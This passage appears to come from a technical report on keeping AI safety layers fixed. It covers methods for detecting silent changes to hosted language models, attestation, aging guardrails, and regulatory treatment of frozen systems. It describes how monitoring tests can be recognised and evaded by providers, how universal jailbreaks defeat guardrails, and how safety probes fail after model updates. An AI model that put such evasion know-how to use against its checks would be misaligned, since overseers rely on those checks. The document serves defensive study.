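To find out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large, the clinic shuffles all 40 answers, 27 of which are "Yes", and splits them into two groups of 20, many times over. Only about 4% of these random splits have a distance of 0.35 or more. Statisticians call this a *permutation test*, and the 4% is its p-value.

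The clinic has to choose a threshold before it looks at the result. At a 5% threshold, it would conclude that the model had changed, but at 1% it would not. A stricter threshold misses more real changes but raises fewer false alarms. If the clinic tests an unchanged model every day, a 5% threshold gives about 18 false alarms a year and a 1% threshold about four. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that avoids this build-up of false alarms by accumulating evidence from one check to the next.

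Researchers often score such tests by AUC, the probability that a changed model produces a larger distance than an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

### Tracking token probabilities

Some providers return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text, usually as logarithms. If a token's probability falls from 50% to 45%, its logarithm falls from −0.69 to −0.80. These numbers contain much more information than a "Yes" or "No", so a test needs far fewer requests.

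In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" several times on each date, requesting one token each time. They average the log probability of each token over that date's requests. The distance between two dates is the average change across tokens, and a permutation test gives the p-value.

To measure how small a change the method can detect, they built a benchmark called TinyChange. It takes a model and makes 58 altered versions by fine-tuning it, removing weights or adding random noise, each in a range of strengths. They applied it to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared three methods:

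| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing the text of 50-token answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in cost is more convincing than the difference in accuracy, because the margins of error for the first two methods overlap. Tracking probabilities could reveal even a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but changes made with low-rank adapters were harder to detect. In one small model, one step of adapter training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

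The main obstacle is access to a model's probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) on the gateway OpenRouter, and only 23% returned probabilities.

### Looking for ties

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for the remaining endpoints that uses *border inputs*, prompts that leave the model almost undecided between two tokens. The temperature formula applied earlier to "Sorry" and "Sure" explains why these prompts are so sensitive. With an exact tie, each token appears half the time. Suppose a small change to the weights opens a gap of 0.05 between the two scores. At temperature 1, the lower-scoring token's probability drops only from 50% to 49%, too little to notice. At temperature 0.01, it drops to 0.7%, so that token almost never appears.

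The customer finds border inputs by sending short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get more than one answer. Exact ties should be extremely rare, but rounding and variation between server runs make them common enough to find. If a server's output were fully repeatable, there would be no border inputs, but a single changed answer would be evidence of a change.

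Chauvin and colleagues take 50 reference samples for each of five border inputs, then three new samples of each at every check. Using several inputs reduces false alarms. When an unchanged model is evenly split between two outputs, three samples all agree a quarter of the time, but this happens for all five inputs at once in only about one in 1,000 checks. On TinyChange, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. The best alternative that used only text reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

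Researchers found border inputs on up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The method's most sensitive setting is unavailable when a provider no longer accepts a temperature parameter, as in Anthropic's newer API version.

### Comparing with a trusted copy

If the weights are public, the customer can run its own copy of the model and compare that copy's answers with the provider's. This also shows whether the provider was serving the right model to begin with, which comparing the provider's answers from two dates cannot do.

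*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a provider's model with a local copy on 100 ordinary user prompts. For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the provider and 100 from the local copy, sorts them by how unusual their tokens are for the local model, and notes the position of the provider's answer. If the models are the same, that answer is equally likely to land anywhere, so the positions should spread evenly over the 100 prompts, and clustering indicates that the models differ.

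They tested the method against providers that secretly divert some share of requests to an altered model, and averaged the detection rate over every share from none to all:

| Hidden change | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| Compression to 4 bits | 39% to 64% |
| Compression to 8 bits | 5% to 13% |
| A hidden prompt that undermines refusals | 86% to 90% |

For two of the three models, the test detected 8-bit compression at no more than its 5% false-alarm rate. It was much better at detecting the hidden prompts, which matter more to a safety layer.

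Honest providers' answers also differ from the local copy's, because providers choose their own temperatures, add default system prompts or penalise repeated words, often without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish these choices from cases where a provider uses a different model for, say, 10% of requests. The provider's settings tend to shift all the answers together, while a substitute model adds individual answers that look odd.

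The test scores how unlikely each of 200 answers is under the local copy. It then adjusts the scoring temperature until the scores centre on zero, which removes most of the shared shift, and counts the answers whose scores are still more than three standard deviations too high. The alarm threshold for this count comes from running the local copy in 16 to 19 honest configurations. For short answers from one Qwen model, the alarm required more than seven such answers out of 200.

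Mei and colleagues ran the test on 26 endpoints that appeared honest, based on the providers' own documentation and a short probe. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%, though nobody knows for certain that these endpoints were honest. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute model, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases.

The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. The test detected it 33% of the time with short answers and 69% with longer ones. In one case, with longer answers from the developer's own platform, the test almost never detected the older release, even when a quarter of the answers came from it. This is a serious weakness for checking whether a model is still frozen, because a provider that breaks a freeze may well move the customer to a neighbouring version.

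The four methods need different kinds of access:

| Method | Token probabilities from the provider | Trusted copy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Yes | No | $0.14 a year |
| Border inputs | No | No | $2.20 a year |
| Rank-based uniformity test | No | Yes | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers per test |
| API-TAIL | No | Yes | Under $0.16 and 2 to 8 minutes on a graphics chip per test |

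A customer of a flagship model whose weights are secret can use only the first two.

### What the tests found on live services

Chauvin and colleagues tracked token probabilities on 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They counted only large shifts, with token probabilities changing by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so they probably missed smaller ones. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were to models with open weights. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and one of them, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

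The same monitoring found no change on 19 OpenAI endpoints, including the pinned gpt-4o-2024-08-06, in a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the 3/*p* rule, large changes probably happen no more than once every 2.3 years per endpoint, on average. This is some of the best outside evidence that pinned versions can stay fixed.

The border-input method found changes on eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one. Zhu and colleagues checked four combinations of model and provider against local copies and found significant differences in two, both involving a small Llama model.

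Unofficial resellers did worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) tested 24 endpoints at three services that resell access to well-known models without documenting its source. Eleven endpoints failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84%, while the versions sold under that name scored about 37%. A clinic that buys access this way cannot assume it ever had the model it approved.

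### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm may have a harmless cause. When Zhu and colleagues ran an older text-comparison test on a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, it raised an alarm in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, and when they restored it, the alarm rate fell to 21%. Log-probability tracking also cannot distinguish new chips or server software from new weights. Mei and colleagues' test raised false alarms on the model developer's own endpoint 27% of the time until they added word penalties to the list of honest settings.

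A change can also occur without triggering the alarm, because a one-letter prompt tests the main model and reveals little about a separate guardrail. If a provider loosened the guardrail, the reply to "x" would probably stay the same. To monitor the guardrail, the clinic could keep a set of texts that it only just blocks and send them regularly.

A dishonest provider could also recognise the test. Hardly any real user sends the letter "x" every hour, so the provider could use the old model for that prompt and the new one for all others. Tests that use ordinary prompts are harder to single out, though Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a weaker model can learn to pass some identity checks. Providers can also obstruct tests without meaning to deceive anyone. In September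 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models began to require at least 16 tokens of output when accessed through OpenRouter, which makes one-token checks more expensive.

Contracts are another obstacle. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed nine model developers and found that six have terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

Even a correct alarm doesn't show whether the model became safer or more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues found that some resold models scored lower than the official ones for harmful answers, while others scored nearly twice as high. The clinic has to follow an alarm with its own safety tests. These should cover specific risks, since Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) found in *Test Before You Deploy* that targeted tests can reveal declines that don't show up in overall scores.

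### Could attestation replace these tests?

Attestation could replace much of this guesswork if the signed report covered the weights and every other frozen component. All nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall reviewed offered versioned model names, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model being served was the one evaluated for safety. The hosting company Replicate comes closer because it identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents, but customers still have to trust Replicate to run the deployment that matches the hash.

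In September 2026, Cohere, a Canadian AI company, began offering attested hosting for its Model Vault service (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). The model runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the hardware that hides its memory from the machine's operator. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that the processor and graphics chip produce signed measurements of the firmware, the operating system and the software that serves the model. A program on the customer's side compares these measurements with an approved list and connects only if they match. Each answer also comes with a certificate that the customer's software can check.

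This is close to what the clinic needs, but it has two gaps. Cohere does not list the weights separately among the measured items, so the clinic would have to ask whether the measurements cover them. The approved list can also change, because the customer's program accepts new versions that carry a valid signature. A customer who wants a freeze would have to keep the old list and reject later ones.

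A provider can attest its weights without revealing them. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a design in which open-source server software hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to the signed report. An auditor can separately certify how the weights with that hash performed on a safety benchmark. The customer then knows that the tested weights are the ones running.

Such services were still uncommon in late 2026. Miller estimates in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) that providers using this hardware handled at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. OpenAI said in November that it was testing the technology. Anthropic has published research on it with the stated aims of protecting users' data and preventing theft of its weights, neither of which requires promising customers a fixed version.

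Early results are mixed. The public registry *Is private inference real yet?* records that in May 2026 a customer-side check caught a service answering with a Qwen model instead of the requested DeepSeek model. But only one of the 22 endpoints in the registry's table passed every automatic check, partly because some were offline or no longer existed. Miller describes two security breaches at attested providers in November. One affected a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The other exploited a flaw in the attested software itself, which a correct signature does not fix.

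Attestation also requires trust in the chip makers' keys and firmware, as *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out. A cryptographic proof would avoid this. The provider would publish a commitment to one set of weights, then prove, without revealing the weights, that each answer came from them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents an open-source prototype, FlashProve. Producing a proof takes about 71 to 93 times as long as the model normally takes to process the prompt. The proof applies to a version of the model that uses integer arithmetic. On long texts, or when candidate tokens are nearly tied, the version serving customers may give a different answer, and then even an honest provider cannot prove that answer. For now, proofs might suit occasional spot checks but not every patient's question.

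### Detecting a broken freeze and preventing one

A device locked by fuses will not start a changed version, so the change never reaches a user. Testing a hosted model's answers, by contrast, can detect a change only after it has happened. In the border-input study, a change counted only after it had lasted four days. If the clinic's app answered 1,000 questions a day, the new model would have answered about 4,000 questions by then.

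Checking an attestation before each request detects a change faster, because the clinic's software can stop before it sends any questions to the wrong model. The patients then get no answer, and the clinic still cannot make the provider restore the old version.

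## What happens when a flaw is found in something that cannot be patched?

If a product can't be patched, the manufacturer can fix a flaw only in units it hasn't built yet. Owners of existing units have to accept the flaw, add another protection around the device, or replace the device. The problem is worse for a learned safety layer, because people look for ways around it and can reuse a successful attack on every identical unit. But a bad update can also reach every unit at once, so freezing the layer is sometimes still safer.

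### Flaws in read-only start-up code

When a phone starts, the first program it runs is usually stored in mask ROM, which nobody can rewrite. In September 2019 a researcher published checkm8, which exploits a flaw in this program on Apple's A5 to A11 chips, found in iPhones from the 4S to the X and in some iPads, watches and Apple TVs. Somebody holding the device can use the flaw to run any code on it until the next restart. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion documented the flaw for the CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that tracks security vulnerabilities. The only certain remedy they could name was a device with a different chip. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, limited the damage, because an attacker still could not read the data it guarded without the owner's PIN or fingerprint.

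The next two generations of chips had a flaw of the same kind. A security company published it in June 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026). It affects phones from the iPhone XS to the iPhone 11 series, but not those with later chips. TechSpot notes that the iPhone 11 will receive new software for at least another year, so its owners can update everything except the program that starts the phone. Attackers cannot use the flaw over the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* says the main danger is to stolen, seized or unattended devices, and recommends newer hardware.

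In 2018, researchers published a flaw in the start-up code of the Nintendo Switch's processor. Nintendo had shipped about 15 million consoles by then, and HotHardware's *Every Nintendo Switch Now Hackable Thanks To An Unpatchable NVIDIA Tegra Exploit* reported that all of them were vulnerable. The flaw let owners run software that Nintendo had not approved, including pirated games. Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018) reported that some new consoles had corrected chips by July. The correction was easy to make at the factory, but nobody could load it onto a console already sold, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in PC Perspective's *Thou shalt not have unapproved fun on thy Nintendo Switch* (2018). For the older consoles, Nintendo relied on a control outside the hardware. TechRadar's *Nintendo Switch hardware patch reportedly found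 in brand new units* reports that it banned consoles running pirated games from online play.

The maker of an AI device that works offline can't deter tampering by threatening to cut off online service. As with the Switch, the person trying to get around the device's restrictions may also be its owner, so the need for physical access offers little protection.

A flaw in one unit can also let an attacker compromise all the others. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, describes research on Siemens S7-1500 industrial controllers, which all contain the same secret key material. An attacker with the security chip from one controller could produce altered firmware that others in the series accept. If Siemens had given each controller its own key, the attacker would have gained control of only one.

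### From accidental faults to deliberate attacks

Embedded safety standards such as IEC 61508 deal mainly with part failures and design mistakes. A worn part affects one unit at a time. If a manufacturer sells 100,000 heaters, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a worn part disables its cut-off, about ten heaters lose their protection in a typical year. Now suppose 100,000 devices share one frozen filter, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody publishes a prompt that defeats it. The average is still ten devices a year, but in almost every year no device loses its protection, and in a year when such a prompt is published, all 100,000 do.

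For a filter, 1 in 10,000 is also far too optimistic. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says the institute has found universal jailbreaks, which override safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success, and at least one of 43 attempts would succeed with roughly 95% probability.

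An attacker who has captured a device can keep trying attacks on it for years without being noticed, whereas the provider of a hosted model can notice failed attempts and close the attacker's account.

Attacks on the best-defended models are becoming harder. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates attackers' costs for four leading models and finds that they differ by more than a hundredfold. For the two strongest models, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated 14,000 dollars. That is expensive for an attack on one device, but a jailbreak at that price that worked on 100,000 devices would cost 14 cents per device.

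### How fixed guardrails age

A fixed guardrail can become less effective within months even if nobody targets it. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of the attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, so the increase came only from changes in which jailbreaks were popular. A detector that attackers can study at home would probably get worse faster.

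Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them new and the rest from public collections. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The model with the smallest gap, 6.5 points, scored only 56.2% on the public prompts. Developers may have trained their models on the public prompts, though Young cannot prove it.

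The new prompts may also be harder. Young wrote them to succeed, and 135 of the 145 are harmful, whereas the public set includes many harmless conversations that even a permissive filter correctly lets through. The difference in the share of harmful prompts explains little of Qwen3Guard's drop, since it blocked 82% of all the harmful prompts in the test.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a guardrail with 1.7 billion parameters that the Chinese security company Sangfor put into service on 30 March 2026. Over the next two months or so, 15 kinds of threat appeared that it did not handle. On six of them, the March version had F1 scores between 22 and 84. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a filter misses harmful text or blocks harmless text. The March version caught only 43% of harmful requests about gambling and, for another threat, blocked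 67% of the harmless messages.

The six threats were on the list because the guardrail had failed on them, so these scores do not measure its performance on all traffic. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, which sells the product. But 15 gaps in about two months is a useful warning to anyone planning to freeze a similar filter for ten years.

A product can also outgrow its filter by moving to another country. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested eight guard models on conversations that either kept or broke a written policy. They used English and ten African languages, and measured F1:

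| Guard model | Policy and conversation in English | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard (8B) | 36.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 63.7 | 41.8 |
| DynaGuard (8B) | 82.1 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 52.0 |

Seven of the eight did worse outside English. Some of the decline may come from translation errors, because the conversations were machine-translated and native speakers checked samples in only four languages. Refusals trained into a model do not always follow this pattern. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), 22 of the 61 model configurations were easier to defeat in English than in languages with little training data. A manufacturer therefore has to test each language it plans to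 support and leave the others out of the operational design domain.

A classifier can sometimes handle topics it was not trained on. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small classifier whose developers withheld certain risky topics from its training and then tested it on them. Accuracy dropped notably only for copyright violations, to 62.2%. However, the withheld topics came from the same dataset as the training examples, and the prompts were not written in response to the classifier.

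### Freezing the guardrail while the model changes

If a developer freezes only the guardrail, updating the main model can change how often the guardrail flags harmless prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal numbers instead of its text. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a newer version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by half or more in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

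After the model updates, the probes' scores shifted as a group, so more harmless prompts landed above the old threshold. Checking AUC, a common test, would have missed this because the probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, and their AUC changed by at most 0.0058. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) covered 2,520 combinations of monitor and update and found that some monitors are much more fragile than others.

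A filter that reads only text avoids this particular fault, because its input does not depend on the model's internal numbers.

### How much rapid updates help

Updates work well against gradual change. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own past decisions, without new human labels. With a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of attacks over the whole period, while the fixed one missed about 4%. But the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attempts from two kinds of automated attack that did not appear in the data, because it could not learn from its own labels about attacks it had never recognised.

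At this point, Sangfor's staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Software then generates and checks training data and retrains the guardrail. One round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's earlier manual process. The final version scored between 96 and 99 on the six threats. The system handled 14 of the 15 threats, and staff took over the remaining one, which involved a language with little training data.

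Training on one threat hardly helped with unrelated ones. After the first update, the score on the threat it targeted rose from 73 to 97, while the score on the next threat rose only from 22 to 25. Designers therefore cannot count on broad training to prepare a frozen filter for every later threat.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) also warns that retraining a guardrail on a new threat may weaken its detection of old ones. To guard against this, Ming and colleagues retrain from the beginning on the data kept from every round. They release a version only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

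### A bad update and a good one

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a file of new detection rules to Windows computers running its software. The rules used 21 input values, but the program on the computers supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million computers by then. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand because the computers could not stay on long enough to receive the correction. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

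An update freeze would have prevented this, but so would sending the file to a few thousand computers first. CrowdStrike later introduced such staged releases for its detection rules.

NASA's Voyager 1 shows that a remote update can work around failed hardware. The spacecraft left Earth in 1977 and began sending unreadable data in November 2023. Engineers traced the problem to a failed memory chip that held part of the program for one of the spacecraft's computers. No single free space elsewhere was large enough for all the affected code, so they divided it into pieces, stored these in different places and corrected the references between them. They sent the first part of the repair on 18 April 2024. Signals took about 22.5 hours each way, and two days later the engineers received readable data about the spacecraft's condition for the first time in five months.

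Voyager's code was correct, but a hardware part wore out, which can happen in any device that has to last for decades. If its program had been in read-only memory, the spacecraft would have kept sending nonsense.

### Comparing the two risks

A rough calculation can compare the expected loss from a freeze with the loss from keeping an update channel. Suppose people find *r* serious flaws a year in a product that stays in service for *T* years, and each costs *D* dollars for every year it remains open. In a frozen product, about *rT* flaws appear, and each stays open for *T*/2 years on average. In an updatable product, each flaw stays open only for the time *w* it takes to fix. But each of the *U* updates has a chance *b* of failing at a cost of *B*, and every year there is a chance *c* that an attacker takes over the channel and causes a loss of *A*:

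```
frozen    = r × D × T² / 2
updatable = r × D × T × w  +  U × b × B  +  T × c × A
```

The next table applies this to two invented products with a ten-year life and one update for each flaw. In both, an open flaw costs 1 million dollars a year, and a fix takes a tenth of a year. Each update has a 1% chance of failing, and a failure costs 20 million dollars. The yearly chance of a takeover is 0.1%, and a takeover would cost 50 million dollars.

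| | Heater cut-off | Language filter |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws found per year | 0.001 | 2 |
| **Expected loss if frozen** | **$50,000** | **$100 million** |
| Flaws open until fixed | $1,000 | $2 million |
| Failed updates | $2,000 | $4 million |
| Takeover of the channel | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| **Expected loss if updatable** | **$503,000** | **$6.5 million** |

Freezing the code cuts the heater's loss to a tenth of what it would be with updates, but makes the filter's loss about fifteen times larger. Almost all of the heater's loss with updates comes from the update channel, which an attacker could misuse even if the manufacturer never sent an update. With these figures, the two options have equal losses at about one serious flaw every 94 years. Nobody has measured a language filter in which flaws are nearly that rare, and two flaws a year is a low estimate compared with the 15 gaps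 that Sangfor found in about two months.

A freeze therefore suits code that engineers have verified so thoroughly that they expect almost no flaws, in a product whose surroundings will not change. It is also more attractive when a failed update would be very expensive or when the manufacturer cannot protect its signing key for the whole service life. The expected loss from a freeze grows with the square of the service life, so replacing the frozen filter with a new version every year for ten years would reduce expected losses from 100 million dollars to 10 million, before counting the price of the replacements.

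The formula treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 50 million dollars as equal to a certain loss of 50,000. A manufacturer that could not survive the larger loss should give it more weight. Some laws also require manufacturers to supply security updates whatever the calculation shows.

### Remedies short of patching

An expiry date limits how long a flaw can cause harm. Some smoke alarms already signal after about ten years that the owner should replace them. An AI device could disable its riskier functions on a set date, as long as it has a clock or counter that the owner cannot turn back. This remedy does not suit a function that someone depends on when it shuts off, such as a pacemaker's.

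The manufacturer can also build in a second, more limited mode from the start. A medical assistant, for example, could switch from answering questions freely to showing a fixed set of leaflets. If the device has no network connection, somebody has to tell the owner by letter or through the press to make the switch. The device could also switch by itself, for example after 20 blocked requests in an hour. This would slow an attacker who used the device through its normal interface, but not one who had copied the weights to another computer.

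External barriers remain useful because they do not depend on the faulty part. Apple's Secure Enclave still protected some data after checkm8, and a bank can refuse a large payment even if the agent's own spending limit has failed. Such barriers, like the fixed limits on an agent's actions, do little against bad advice.

Replacement and recall remove the flaw from devices, but only from those that owners return. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out that a downloaded model cannot be recalled.

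A recall can sometimes fix a device without replacing its hardware. In August 2017 the FDA announced a recall of about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States because of a security flaw in their radio link. Patients kept their pacemakers and went to a clinic, where staff installed new firmware in about three minutes. Based on earlier updates, the manufacturer expected about 0.003% of the devices to stop working completely, or 14 of the 465,000. Requiring a visit makes updates slow, but it also means an attacker has to reach patients one at a time. The same requirement would reduce the largest drawback of making the heater in the calculation updatable.

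### Can an update channel only tighten restrictions?

A manufacturer might freeze everything except a small channel for signed messages that can remove permissions but never add them. For the payment agent described earlier, the fixed code could be:

```
if the signature is valid and the message is new:
    limit  = min(limit, new_limit)
    payees = payees that are on both lists
```

A message can lower the agent's payment limit or remove payees, but it cannot raise the limit or add payees. The code sets the new limit to the minimum of the old limit and the one in the message, and it keeps a payee only if the name is on both the old list and the message's list. An engineer can prove from these two lines of code that the channel is one-way in this narrow sense. An attacker who stole the signing key could stop all payments but could not authorise one that wasn't already allowed.

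A learned filter needs more care, because retraining it may let through text that it used to block. Lowering its blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 is one-way, since the filter still blocks everything it blocked before. The manufacturer can also make a one-way change by keeping the old filter, adding a second one and blocking whatever either of them rejects. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* proposes a similar arrangement, with a new classifier for each new threat, but it also updates the router that decides which classifier sees which text. That design is not one-way, because changing the router could send an old threat to the wrong classifier.

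The mistakes of added filters also accumulate. If ten filters each block 1% of harmless messages and their errors are independent, together they block almost 10%. In *Rapid Response* (2024), a few examples of a new attack were enough to cut that attack's success rate sharply, but refusals of harmless requests generally also rose.

Removing permissions does not always reduce harm. A message that lowers the heater's maximum temperature to 5 degrees makes a fire less likely but may let the pipes freeze. A filter that blocks every mention of overdoses also blocks the advice to call an ambulance. An attacker with a stolen key could cause such harm on purpose in every unit at once.

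A restriction-only channel also cannot repair a guardrail that blocks too much. Ten of the eleven large shifts that Shire and Kim found were toward blocking too much. They could correct the false-alarm rate by choosing a new threshold from stored harmless prompts, but that usually meant raising the threshold, which this channel would forbid. Allowing the threshold to be raised is also dangerous. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the stored prompts with harmful ones, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

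For the same reason, the manufacturer cannot take back a mistaken restriction. It could make each restriction expire after 90 days unless it sends a renewal. When a restriction expired, the device would return to its original permissions, which engineers had at least tested. But an attacker could block the renewals and wait for the restriction to expire, which would reopen the old flaw.

The manufacturer should therefore test a new restriction for both kinds of error before sending it. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) sets out such a test for safety classifiers. A change is acceptable only if the share of harmful text the classifier catches and the share of harmless text it blocks both stay within limits chosen beforehand. The code that reads the messages also needs testing. CrowdStrike's file contained only detection rules, but it crashed the computers before those rules could block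 anything.

Finally, the manufacturer can decide at release which functions no message may switch off, such as the heater's frost protection or the advice to call an ambulance. This limits the damage a mistake or a stolen key can do, but it also means the manufacturer cannot use the channel to switch off one of those functions if it turns out to have a flaw.

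## Do laws and regulators require a freeze, allow it or forbid it?

None of the regimes compared here requires a manufacturer to freeze an AI system permanently. Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and cars approve a particular version and control how it may change, so approved products often stay the same between reviews. Cybersecurity laws discourage a freeze because manufacturers are expected to deal with flaws for years after the sale. An unpatchable product can still be lawful, mainly when it has no data connection or its flaws would be very hard to exploit.

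### Medical devices in the United States

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA called an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use. The manufacturer can still replace a locked algorithm with a new version, so it is not necessarily frozen. By the FDA's definition, a language model that picks its words partly at random is not locked, even if nobody ever changes its weights.

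A manufacturer normally has to return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a *predetermined change control plan*, the FDA reviews planned changes along with the original device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, the protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely impact.

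One early device with such a plan was Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software analyses an ultrasound image of the heart and tells the user how to move the probe, so that a nurse without ultrasound training can take usable pictures. A plan for retraining it might look like this (the details and figures are invented):

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Retrain the network that judges image quality, using scans from more models of probe. The purpose of the software stays the same. |
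| Protocol | Test each new version on scans from 300 patients whose data played no part in training. Release it only if it judges at least 92% correctly, and at least 90% for each model of probe. |
| Impact assessment | The network might accept a poor image, and a doctor might then miss fluid around the heart. A cardiologist therefore still reviews every image. |

Suppose the first retrained version judges 94% of the scans correctly and passes the test with every probe. The company can release it without asking the FDA again. If the next version scores 91%, the company has to keep the earlier version. If the company also wants the software to diagnose heart failure, it needs a new application, because the plan doesn't cover a new purpose.

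The plan is optional, so a manufacturer may leave the approved version unchanged. For a learned safety filter, a plan could specify the tests without listing every future attack. Sangfor's release rule, described earlier, could serve as a protocol because it sets limits for both new and earlier threats. But the FDA has to judge the changes in advance, and "retrain against whatever attacks appear" may be too vague for that.

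US law also makes it difficult to sell a connected medical device that nobody can patch. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to any device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Applicants must plan to monitor for security flaws, release patches on a regular cycle, and act faster when a flaw is critical. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly, so even a USB port counts. The law does not require patches to be delivered over a network, though, so installing them during clinic visits, as was done with the pacemakers in 2017, could plausibly be enough.

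### Aircraft

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, currently limits its machine learning guidance to models that engineers train in advance and freeze for approval. Issue 02 of its concept paper excludes models that continue to learn in service. Applicants also have to keep the data, the trained model and the software under configuration control, so the version records that assessors look for in embedded software extend to training data.

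Issue 02 would initially exclude learned components, even frozen ones, at the two highest software assurance levels, where a failure could destroy the aircraft or seriously injure people on board. The limit would apply however well the applicant has tested the network, but EASA expects to reconsider it as experience grows. Complete checks of a frozen network, like those in the Safety Nets described earlier, might eventually help justify relaxing it.

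The paper is early guidance for applicants, and EASA warns that it is neither definitive nor detailed. It covers software that assists people or works in a team with them. Issue 02 does not yet cover hybrid AI, which combines several techniques. EASA includes large language models in that group.

In June 2026 the agency published a successor, Proposed Issue 03, for a consultation that closed on 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. It also explores advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Engineers can train a reinforcement learning system in a simulator and freeze it before it enters service, so adding the technique to the guidance does not by itself permit an aircraft to learn in flight.

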